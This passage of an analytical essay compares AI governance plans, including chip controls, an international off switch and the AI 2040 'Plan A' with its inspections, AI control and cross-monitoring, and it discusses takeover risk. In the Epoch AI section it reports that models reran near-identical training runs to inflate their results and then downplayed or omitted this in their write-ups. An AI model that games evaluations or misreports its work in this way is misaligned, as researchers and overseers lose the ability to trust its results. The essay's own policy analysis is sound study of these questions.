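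METR's remark about training compute doesn't settle this, because a company can run many more small experiments without training a larger final model. The employees' accounts suggest the company did. One told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more with AI. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, quotes another as being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code".

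The 36 percent is an estimate, because Tadepalli infers the extra research compute from what a sensible company would do. According to Barlark, the weakest point is the assumption that additional chips cost no more than the ones a company already has. If Anthropic had to take them from paying customers, it may have added fewer. But for AI to account for the full 80 percent, the cost of an extra chip would have to rise about 2.5 times with every doubling, which seems steep. Figures on how Anthropic divides its compute might have helped. METR had planned to check how much went to capabilities and how much to safety, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

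The evidence so far favours a middle position. AI has made software progress much faster, and METR's results contradict the prediction that a shortage of chips would prevent this. But the acceleration happened at one of the companies with the most chips, and it may have required many of them, so it is weak evidence of how fast a project with 1 percent as many could go.

### Epoch AI's test of machine invention

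A month before METR published its measurements of people working with AI, Epoch AI published a test of AI working alone, which is closer to what Hobbhahn and Clymer have in mind. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch asked two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a better way of training a model after its initial training. Epoch compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access. Each got a strong existing method to improve on and 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments.

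Neither Sol's method nor Fable 5's came close to matching SDPO's gain. On a generous reading, Sol's achieved 35 percent of it, but made training much slower. After adjusting for the slowdown and excluding gains from repeated runs, Epoch estimated 15 percent, which Sol apparently achieved by copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all.

Both models also repeated almost identical training runs, which would eventually give even a useless method a lucky score. Their reasoning shows they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

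Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training still didn't match it. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding the method without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Fable 5 also fell short, even when Epoch gave it the text of the paper. So the models had trouble implementing good ideas as well as coming up with them.

More chips would not obviously have helped, since the models were already using some of the chips they had to try for lucky results. This counts against an imminent software-only explosion, but the evidence comes from one task, and Owen and Bye say recent models do far better than those of a year earlier.

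For compute controls, the amount of compute used, 3,000 GPU-hours, matters as much as the result. If the GPUs were Nvidia H100s, the roughly 760 that a data centre may provide to a Chinese company without a licence under the November 2026 rule could supply that much in about four hours. Once an AI can make discoveries with so little compute, no seriously proposed limit on chips will stop it from trying. It remains unclear how many of those discoveries still work in a very large training run, and testing that takes many more chips.

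### The argument that governance becomes worthless

One commenter on Hobbhahn's post took the pessimistic inference much further, and thought he had severely underestimated open-source AI and secret projects based on it. The big companies were ahead because they could afford more compute, but this advantage might not last once algorithmic research sped up. An untrustworthy employee could leak an idea for a more efficient design much more easily than steal a model's weights. Even if governments agreed to stop large training runs, people might already have open-weight models that needed only some further training to become dangerous.

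Another commenter answered that if algorithms dominate progress, nearly everyone can train superintelligence, and timelines are short, then governance is "more or less useless". This commenter thought planners should mostly ignore such worlds because they can do little to change the outcome there. The first commenter was about 80 percent confident that we live in such a world and did not want to give up on it. People should find ways to measure how far progress depends on algorithms, and plan for the case where it mostly does.

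The second commenter explained the pessimism about governance by arguing that a government needs something close to a monopoly on violence. If it can't control who creates powerful AI, some of those systems will soon be able to form states within the state and resist its rules. In that case, the commenter would abandon all but the most minimal governance and turn to technical safety and alignment. The commenter would also prioritise stronger defences for society, above all against biological attacks, because nobody could count on the government to stop every civilian who wanted to carry one out.

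As supporting evidence, somebody linked to Sky-T1, an open model that its developers trained for $450. That sum covered only additional training on a capable open model that another company had paid to train. The example is good evidence for the worry about models that are already public, but poor evidence that anyone can train a leading model from scratch.

The conclusion about governance also depends on the word "everyone". In the table above, somebody with eight chips is more than four years behind a leader with 100,000, even if efficiency grows tenfold every year and the leader shares every discovery. Four years might be enough to build some of the defences the second commenter wants. A compute limit that eventually fails can still be worth having if people use the time, and because those defences take years to build, it would make little sense to abandon the limit in favour of them.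 The first commenter later became more hopeful about one form of governance, in which many parties inspect one another under agreements that protect their privacy.

Better defences deserve higher priority if progress comes from software, because they work no matter how many chips the attacker needed. But the case for technical safety is weaker than it looks in the scenario the commenters feared most, where thousands of groups can build superintelligence, because an alignment method would help only if nearly all of them used it.

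### Three aims for a limit on chips

Whether a compute control still works when software improves quickly depends on what the control is meant to achieve, and people who argue about this often have different aims in mind.

No fixed limit on chips can stop a capability for good while algorithms keep improving. It can only delay the capability by the number of years in the table, or fewer if research speeds up. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but they would eventually have to restrict computers that people use for ordinary purposes. They could also restrict algorithmic research, as MIRI proposes, but research is much harder to inspect than a data centre. Neither measure would recall a dangerous model whose weights were already public.

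Limits on chips can still slow the leader when progress comes from software, but by less. Suppose a leader's chips grow 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which Bogaart and colleagues say new AI computing capacity has been growing, while its software efficiency triples each year. Its effective compute then grows 7.5-fold a year, and a thousandfold increase takes 3.4 years. If a cap stops the growth in chips, the same increase takes 6.3 years. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the cap lengthens the wait only from 2.1 to 3 years. These figures leave out the cap's effect on experiments, so they probably understate the delay.

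*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) and Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap both make the point that slowing the leader also slows everyone who copies from it. This matters more as more progress comes from software, because copied software lets a follower make up for its missing chips. Export controls limit the follower's chips but leave the leader free to produce better algorithms for it to copy. When progress comes mostly from software, they therefore work well only if the leader can keep its algorithms secret, which strengthens Hobbhahn's case for protecting algorithms as well as weights.

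Limiting chips limits how many automated researchers can run, and in this respect chips matter more after AI research is automated than before. Hobbhahn's range is 10,000 to a million automated researchers, so a company at the top of it that lost 99 percent of its chips would drop to the bottom. If running the researchers became three times as efficient each year, the company would be back at a million in 4.2 years. To keep the number constant, the cap on chips would have to be cut by two-thirds every year. How many researchers a given number of chips can support also depends on the model. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate of nearly two billion AI agents that could soon exist worldwide, but only if they all run on models that need little compute.

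In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose letting companies keep their chips but capping the share they use for capabilities research, leaving the rest for customers and safety work. They estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They think this is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to set up something more durable. In their example, a company spends 64 percent of its compute on capabilities research. Under Greenblatt's formula, the cap would slow that research to a little less than a quarter of its original speed if it covered both automated researchers and their experiments, or to about half if it covered only the experiments.

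A company under such a cap would be strongly tempted to relabel capabilities research as something else. Counting its chips would not reveal this, since the same chips can serve customers in the morning and run automated researchers in the afternoon. Lifland (2026) therefore proposes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that companies regularly report how they use their compute and that outside auditors check the reports. He argues that nearly any limit on AI research short of switching off the chips needs these audited reports, even one that doesn't mention compute, such as a delay before a company may use a new model internally. Otherwise, a company could do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

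## Plans with equally short timelines that put compute first

Eli Lifland, who proposed those audited reports, also wrote *AI 2040* with five co-authors. The plan begins with finding and controlling the world's AI chips, and its authors expect powerful AI roughly as soon as Hobbhahn and Clymer do. Two plans from 2025 with similarly short timelines also put compute first. Together, the three plans suggest that a short timeline alone doesn't lead researchers to give compute a lower priority.

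These plans use chip controls for different purposes. Anthony Aguirre would set a fixed limit below the level of dangerous AI. Two researchers at MIRI would give governments the means to halt AI development whenever they decide to. In *AI 2040*, the United States and China slowly raise a shared ceiling over about a decade.

### Aguirre's caps on training and running

Aguirre is a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology. He published *Keep the Future Human* in March 2025, two months after Hobbhahn's plan. He expects AGI within a few years if nobody intervenes, and argues that people should not build it. He defines AGI as a system that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system with only one or two of these traits, such as a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, can be extremely useful while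 remaining a tool.

He relies mainly on two limits on compute. The first would cap the total compute for any training run at 10<sup>27</sup> operations, ten times the reporting threshold in the 2023 executive order. The second would cap the speed of any AI system at 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, roughly 100,000 H100 chips at full speed. A cluster running at the speed limit would reach the training limit in about 116 days.

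Most proposals limit only training. But a developer can also get more out of a finished model by letting it reason for longer or by running many copies together, and the limit on running models restricts both.

Aguirre sketches how the limits could come into force:

1. The US government tells companies to stop any training run that might exceed the limit. It urges other countries to do the same and warns that it may lift its own pause if they refuse.
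2. Within about a year, companies must register large training runs, and chip makers must build oversight into their products. A linked cluster capable of 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second, or about a thousand H100s, needs regular permission from a remote "governor" to go on computing.
3. The United States, China and any other country that makes advanced chips set up an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Members withhold the best chips from countries that stay out.
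4. Chips report their use directly to the agency, and members give its limits the force of law. The agency can lower them as algorithms improve, or raise them if developers can show that stronger systems are safe.

The American pause could begin almost immediately, even on a short timeline, since it needs neither new hardware nor China's consent. The last step is harder to rely on if timelines are short, because Scher and Thiergart expect that sufficiently secure chips will take years. The agency would also have to keep lowering the limits, because if algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, a fixed cap would allow ten times as much effective compute after just over two years.

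Besides controls on chips, Aguirre would make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three properties, so that victims wouldn't have to prove negligence. But he thinks no one knows how to control superintelligence and suspects that it may be impossible, so he has little reason to put alignment first and hope that it succeeds before the deadline.

### An off switch before a halt

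Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI published *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* in May 2025. They expect AI to outperform human experts at every kind of mental work soon, and they think the default outcome is probably a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. They worry about loss of control, misuse, war between great powers and permanent authoritarian rule. Their report describes four ways in which governments might respond:

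- Light-Touch: governments leave companies to develop AI much as they do now.
- US National Project: the American government races to build advanced AI and then uses it to control AI development everywhere else.
- Threat of Sabotage: countries slow each other down by attacking rival projects or threatening to.
- Off Switch and Halt: countries build the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI, and later use them for an internationally coordinated halt.

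Barnett and Scher favour the last and consider the risk in the other three unacceptable. The technical part of the off switch is mostly control over compute. Governments can't stop AI development unless they know where the chips are and what they are doing, and can shut them down.

When time is short, it helps to separate the ability to halt from the decision to halt. To build an off switch, a government only has to believe that it might one day want one, not that AI is about to become catastrophic. Akash had asked Hobbhahn for similar preparation, and Barnett and Scher centre their strategy on it.

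An off switch for everybody's AI would also give whoever controls it a powerful means of coercion, so a government would want to know who that is before agreeing to be subject to it. The same difficulty comes up in *AI 2040*.

### How Plan A would work

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario that ended either in human extinction or in rule by a small group. Its *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, is a recommendation in the form of a story. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays it to 2040. Thomas Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that he and his co-authors want the transition to take perhaps a decade "as opposed to just a single year".

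Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, gives the end of 2028 as his median date for the full automation of AI research, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of his interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast. That date is about a year later than Hobbhahn's median for an AI that can replace a top researcher.

In the story, AI dominates the American election of 2028, and the new president offers China a deal. The authors simply assume that America acts wisely, but they try to have every other country behave as it would in reality. Neither side trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both are trying to cheat. *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, explains the steps:

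1. The two governments take joint control of new chips. Only a few companies design them and only a few factories make them, all in the United States, China or countries under their influence. The governments order these firms to supply only licensed customers, and each sends inspectors to check.
2. They look for the chips that already exist. Most are in data centres far too large to hide, and sales records lead to many of the others. The authors estimate that this search would find 98.5 percent.
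3. They move these chips to licensed data centres, called whitesites, which the other side's auditors may inspect. New chips go to whitesites too.
4. From the early 2030s, existing companies train stronger models at these sites, up to a ceiling on capability. Both countries raise the ceiling at the same time and by the same amount, and people everywhere can use the resulting AI.
5. In the mid-2030s, the governments stop raising the ceiling when AI reaches the level of the best human experts. They keep it there while researchers, with a huge amount of AI help, work on alignment. In the story this takes until about 2040.

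To discourage either side from leaving the deal, the plan includes "mutually assured compute destruction". Each country puts its new data centres where the other could easily destroy them, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal collapses, the chips built during it are supposed to be destroyed.

Plan A puts compute first but also includes measures like those in Hobbhahn's first layer. The AI systems at the whitesites reason in words that people can read, and AI from other companies and countries monitors them. Outgoing bandwidth is so low that stealing a model over the network would take decades. Alexander writes that the safety case for this period rests mainly on AI control. Hobbhahn proposes much the same safeguards for a company that will wait three months at most, whereas Plan A uses chip controls to give researchers years to use them.

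### The chips that inspectors don't find

The authors calculate that if China hid the missing 1.5 percent of chips and secretly trained AI on them, it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This is one reason they want to finish within about ten years.

In a discussion of its announcement, the AI Futures Project puts the world's computing capacity at the equivalent of about 200 million H100 chips at the start of 2029, so 1.5 percent would be 3 million. A single project might not have all of them. In the branch of the story where China cheats, its secret project has about 500,000.

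A decade seems long for a rival that starts so close to the threshold, and the estimate depends on slowing algorithmic progress as well as limiting chips. In a reply under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, someone speaking for the modellers estimates that a secret project would have about a thirtieth of the compute the leading companies had before the deal. By the catch-up formula used earlier, such a project would match those companies' effective compute in only about three years if efficiency tripled each year. For catching up to take ten years, efficiency could grow by no more than about 40 percent a year.

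The authors do plan to slow algorithmic progress. Regulators would approve some kinds of research and forbid others, and companies would have to publish everything they learn about training, so they would have less reason to pay for discoveries that competitors can copy. But a secret project could also use every published discovery. According to a participant in the AI Futures Project discussion, Romeo Dean, another author, has accepted that most of the slowdown will have to come from regulation.

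One commenter doubted that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two. He imagined an Indian company releasing a model that seems subtly cleverer, and an overworked American agency taking months to respond, by which time everybody has copied the technique. If he is right, and algorithmic efficiency would otherwise have tripled each year, it would still grow about 1.7-fold each year, and the secret project would catch up in about six years.

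These catch-up times are probably too pessimistic for Plan A, since they assume that every improvement works equally well on a small cluster. Another commenter estimated that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. A secret project would also have trouble replacing chips that wear out. The modellers take more of this into account, and they estimate about a 10 percent chance that a secret project reaches the level of top human experts undetected before 2040. They think the deal is about five times as likely as that to dissolve or seriously weaken by then.

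### Costs, odds and the case against a shutdown

The inspection equipment is cheap by the industry's standards. Rodriguez and Cox report that it would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre, or $10 million to $100 million for a $10 billion centre. Alexander says the monitoring technology would take one or two years to get ready, so engineers would have to start by 2027 or 2028 for a deal in 2029.

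The authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Kokotajlo estimates that even if it does happen, the risk of total catastrophe is about 15 percent, and he compares the plan to making everyone play Russian roulette. His estimate is a little lower than Greenblatt's later estimate of takeover risk under Plan A, and about half of Lifland's.

Even with a risk that high, the authors reject a complete halt, which they call Plan S, mainly because they expect any agreement to break down eventually. *Introducing Plan A* cites the nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia, which lasted a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which lasted barely two years. If researchers have made little progress when a halt ends, the world is back in the same race. Under Plan A, they would at least have had years of help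 from expert-level AI. The authors also think governments would find a shutdown harder to accept than Plan A.

The commenter who distrusted regulators proposed making a collapse less dangerous by having governments destroy many of the existing chips, the factories and the lithography machines, and disperse the engineers who know how to build them. He guessed that starting again would take 10 to 20 years, leaving time to negotiate another deal. In the AI Futures Project discussion, one of the authors replied that this was plausibly as good as Plan A or better. The worry was that 100,000 hidden chips might be decisive in a world without AI, even though they would give a country little advantage in a world full of it.

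Somebody from Lightcone, whose staff also worked on the scenario, suggested severely restricting the supply of chips while letting algorithms improve, and thought this might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. So the authors' preference for a rising ceiling over stricter limits on compute is fairly weak, and some of their collaborators would rely even more on restricting chips.

### What the authors of the earlier plans said

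Mowshowitz collects responses in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, including praise from Hobbhahn, Greenblatt and Shlegeris for slightly different things.

Hobbhahn's first reaction to the plan was that "too many low probability things have to go right". He initially took this to mean the plan was unrealistic, but then decided that the problem is very hard and that this is the best plan available. He hopes for much more work on it, especially from the people determined to build AGI. His 2025 plan had a different purpose, since he wrote it for a company that won't wait, and he had already welcomed the idea of a plan built around governance. Still, he now treats long odds slightly differently. He left treaties out in 2025 because he didn't expect them, but in 2026 he recommended work on a plan that depends on one.

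Greenblatt is a co-author, so his approval is weak evidence of how outsiders see the plan. He calls it the best plan anyone has written up and thinks pushing for something like it is worthwhile, though he says it is unlikely to happen. This is consistent with his October 2025 framework, in which he gave Plan A the lowest risk but thought most effort should go to Plans C and D. He also likes that a partial version would help, because verification and strong transparency are very useful on their own. If he is right, work towards Plan A is worth more than its chance of complete success suggests, which slightly weakens his earlier case for focusing on other plans.

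Shlegeris praises *AI 2040* as the best summary of the range of possible plans, which is not quite an endorsement of Plan A. His praise isn't a change of view, because that range includes Plan D, which grew out of his own scenario, and he had long considered the risk without coordination unacceptable.

### Whether the two governments would agree

Many critics think America or China would never accept the deal. Mowshowitz reports an argument that China might accept equality in AI but not a treaty that preserves an American lead, while America will insist on staying ahead. If both claims are true, no deal would satisfy both countries. Alexander answers that China is losing the race, so an enforced tie would favour it. This explains why China might agree, but it makes American agreement harder to explain, because the United States would be giving up a lead it could otherwise keep.

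A commenter on the AI Futures Project announcement objected that the scenario treats "China" as a single actor, when a deal that makes ordinary Chinese people rich might reduce the power of the leaders who have to sign it. Someone replied that those leaders would lose much more power if America built superintelligence first. That argument would persuade them only if they believed superintelligence was coming, and the same is true of leaders in Washington. Under the AI Futures Project's own post, another commenter predicted that an alarmed American government would take over the AI companies rather than negotiate with China, because a takeover would be simpler and more popular.

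Mowshowitz responds to all such predictions that politics can change very quickly. In January 2020 hardly anyone expected governments to close most businesses and hand out trillions of dollars, yet they soon did. The pandemic shows that governments can accept enormous costs at home, but it is poor evidence that the United States and China would trust each other's inspectors.

Kokotajlo has a better precedent for cooperation between enemies. Rodriguez and Cox quote him comparing Plan A to the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials planned together constantly while Soviet spies stole secrets from the Manhattan Project. But those governments had a common enemy that was already attacking one of them. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He expects Chinese developers to slow down as well, because they copy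 so much. He suggests, among other measures, a looser version of Larsen and Dean's cap that would allow up to 20 percent of compute for research. Regulating American companies first would let compute controls start without a treaty, though a president would still risk being accused of helping China.

### What a collapse would leave behind

Under Plan A, companies keep building data centres but may not use them to race towards superintelligence. If the deal fails, they can immediately switch all of that compute to research. The researcher Tom Davidson calls the growing stock of chips "dry tinder". Kokotajlo accepts that there might be ten or even a hundred times as much compute as when the deal began, so he wants the new data centres destroyed.

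Davidson's objection is strongest if research depends heavily on chips, which is also when chip controls work best. In that case, a shortage of compute might have prevented an intelligence explosion if there had been no deal. Ten years of building up compute under Plan A would remove that shortage, so a failed Plan A could be worse than no plan. In Greenblatt's formula, ten times as many chips make fully automated research ten times as fast.

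A review called *Plan A by AI 2040* questions whether speed is a major cause of the danger and predicts that the risk will depend on how much people know about alignment. That defence is reasonable if the deal collapses in 2039, after years of AI-assisted research, but much less reassuring if the deal collapses in 2032, when there are already many more chips and researchers have learned little.

Destroying the chips would remove the problem if somebody actually did it, but by then it would be extremely expensive. In the scenario, most people have lost their jobs and live on a dividend whose size depends on the amount of compute, so bombing the data centres would wipe out much of their income. This gives both governments a strong reason to keep the deal, but also a reason to doubt that the other would carry out the threat. The threat has to be believable because the deal has about even odds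 of failing or weakening before 2040.

### Power over the chips

Ramez Naam, whom Mowshowitz quotes, considers the plan a recipe for authoritarianism. He accepts that its authors mean to prevent this, but thinks their restrictions violate at least the spirit of the US Constitution's protections for free speech and against unreasonable searches. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander relays a Washington insider's complaint that people in Silicon Valley regularly describe ordinary regulation as something only a world dictatorship could enforce.

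Alexander is right about the chips. Most people will never own a cluster that inspectors would visit, and governments already register and inspect much less dangerous things. Naam's objection is stronger against limits on research, which Plan A needs to keep a secret project a decade behind. Such limits require officials to judge ideas as well as count machines.

The plan's defenders also compare it with the alternatives. Kokotajlo fears that without a deal, a few chief executives or one president will command an army of AI systems that nobody else can match. His proposed remedy includes publishing how companies train their models, so that people can see which values developers are putting into them. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks many critics overlook how the design spreads power. A system of mutual destruction lets a few governments stop everyone's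 AI, including their own. He considers this much better than a switch that lets them cut off only their opponents.

Buterin doesn't know whether superintelligence is near. He suggests that people who expect it soon and people who expect AI to remain an ordinary technology agree in advance on events that would justify a slowdown, such as a super-pandemic or unemployment above 25 percent. The second group could accept this because they don't expect the events to happen. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would keep the promise, since developers have already pushed ahead despite several warning signs that people once considered obvious.

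*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises the plan for having no decision procedures. Inspectors can establish how many chips a country has, but somebody still has to decide when to raise the ceiling and what to do if Washington and Beijing disagree about whether a model is safe. These decisions would largely determine how the deal distributes power.

### If ten years are not enough

Plan A is useful only if alignment is too hard to solve during a race but solvable before the deal ends. Lifland puts the chance of avoiding takeover at 25 percent under Plan D and 72 percent under Plan A. If Plan A would succeed wherever Plan D does, these estimates suggest a 47 percent chance that Plan A avoids a takeover that Plan D would not, and a 28 percent chance that both fail.

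Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, would put many more cases in the last group. He calls *AI 2040* the best concrete vision of a good future he has seen, but expects people working with AI on alignment to converge on wrong answers and keep going. His main hope for Plan A is that it would produce enough alarming evidence to persuade world leaders to shut down AI development. On this view, chip controls are valuable because they make it easier to change course. Barnett and Scher want an off switch for a similar reason.

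Another critic, writing under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thinks people would lose control well before 2040. He argues that a million AI systems as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann would not stay within any political order, however closely inspectors watched them. The reply in the AI Futures Project discussion is to stop at whatever level of capability AI control can still handle, and to continue the pause if alignment takes longer than expected.

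That answer assumes that developers can recognise the level at which control fails before they pass it. Kokotajlo warns that they might notice a scheming AI too late. The pause also can't continue indefinitely if the deal is likely to decay and a secret project may be catching up. Kokotajlo thinks alignment is probably solvable if governments carry out Plan A really well, but overall he expects that people won't solve it in time.

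### The premises side by side

| Plan | Expected date | Difficulty of alignment | Actor addressed | Political will |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | None given | Anything from trivial to extremely hard | Anyone who wants to reduce the risk | Standards may become law |
| Bowman | Probably before 2030 | Unknown; AI will have to do much of the research | Anthropic | Companies act first, and governments perhaps later |
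| Hobbhahn | 2027 | No breakthrough to rely on in time | Leading companies | No major treaty, and a delay of three months at most |
| Clymer | By January 2028 | Unknown | One responsible developer | Probably low, but a pause comes first if it is plausible |
| Greenblatt (2025) | Early arrival plausible | Much safer with years than with months | Governments, companies or a small team | Several levels, with most effort on the low ones |
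| Aguirre | Within a few years | No known way to control superintelligence | Governments and the public | Has to grow |
| Barnett and Scher | Soon | Very hard; extinction is a likely result of racing | Governments and governance researchers | Has to grow, with the off switch ready first |
| *AI 2040* | End of 2028 (Kokotajlo's median) | Probably solvable in years, not months | The American and Chinese governments | A 5 to 20 percent chance of enough |

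The dates differ too little to explain the different priorities. The plans differ more in whether they treat the date as fixed. Hobbhahn takes 2027 as given and looks for measures that fit into the time left, which makes slow measures less attractive. *AI 2040* starts from a similar forecast but looks for a way to change the date, so a short timeline makes gaining time more urgent.

Pessimism about alignment makes authors more likely to favor compute controls, but the link is weak. Clymer doesn't know how hard alignment is and would take a long pause if he could get one. Kokotajlo is more hopeful than Soares and still puts compute first. Among authors who put compute first, how hard they expect alignment to be seems mainly to affect how they would use the controls. Those who think alignment can be solved with AI help want a limit that rises over time, while those who doubt it want a fixed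 cap or a halt.

The plans divide more clearly by intended reader. All three compute-first plans call on governments to act, while Bowman, Hobbhahn and Clymer write for companies. Karnofsky addresses everyone and doesn't rank his measures, so he fits neither group well.

*AI 2040* is not much more optimistic about politics than Hobbhahn. It describes a deal that it says will probably not happen, so that a good plan exists if governments become willing. Hobbhahn's rule that a 10 percent chance calls for a plan rests on the same reasoning, and the odds *AI 2040* gives for Plan A are in the same range.

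Greenblatt's work offers the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because he helped write *AI 2040* and also recommended putting most effort into companies with little time and few willing leaders. With broadly the same view of the danger, he ranks compute controls first when he asks what governments should do and much lower when he asks where a worried researcher's next year of work would help most.
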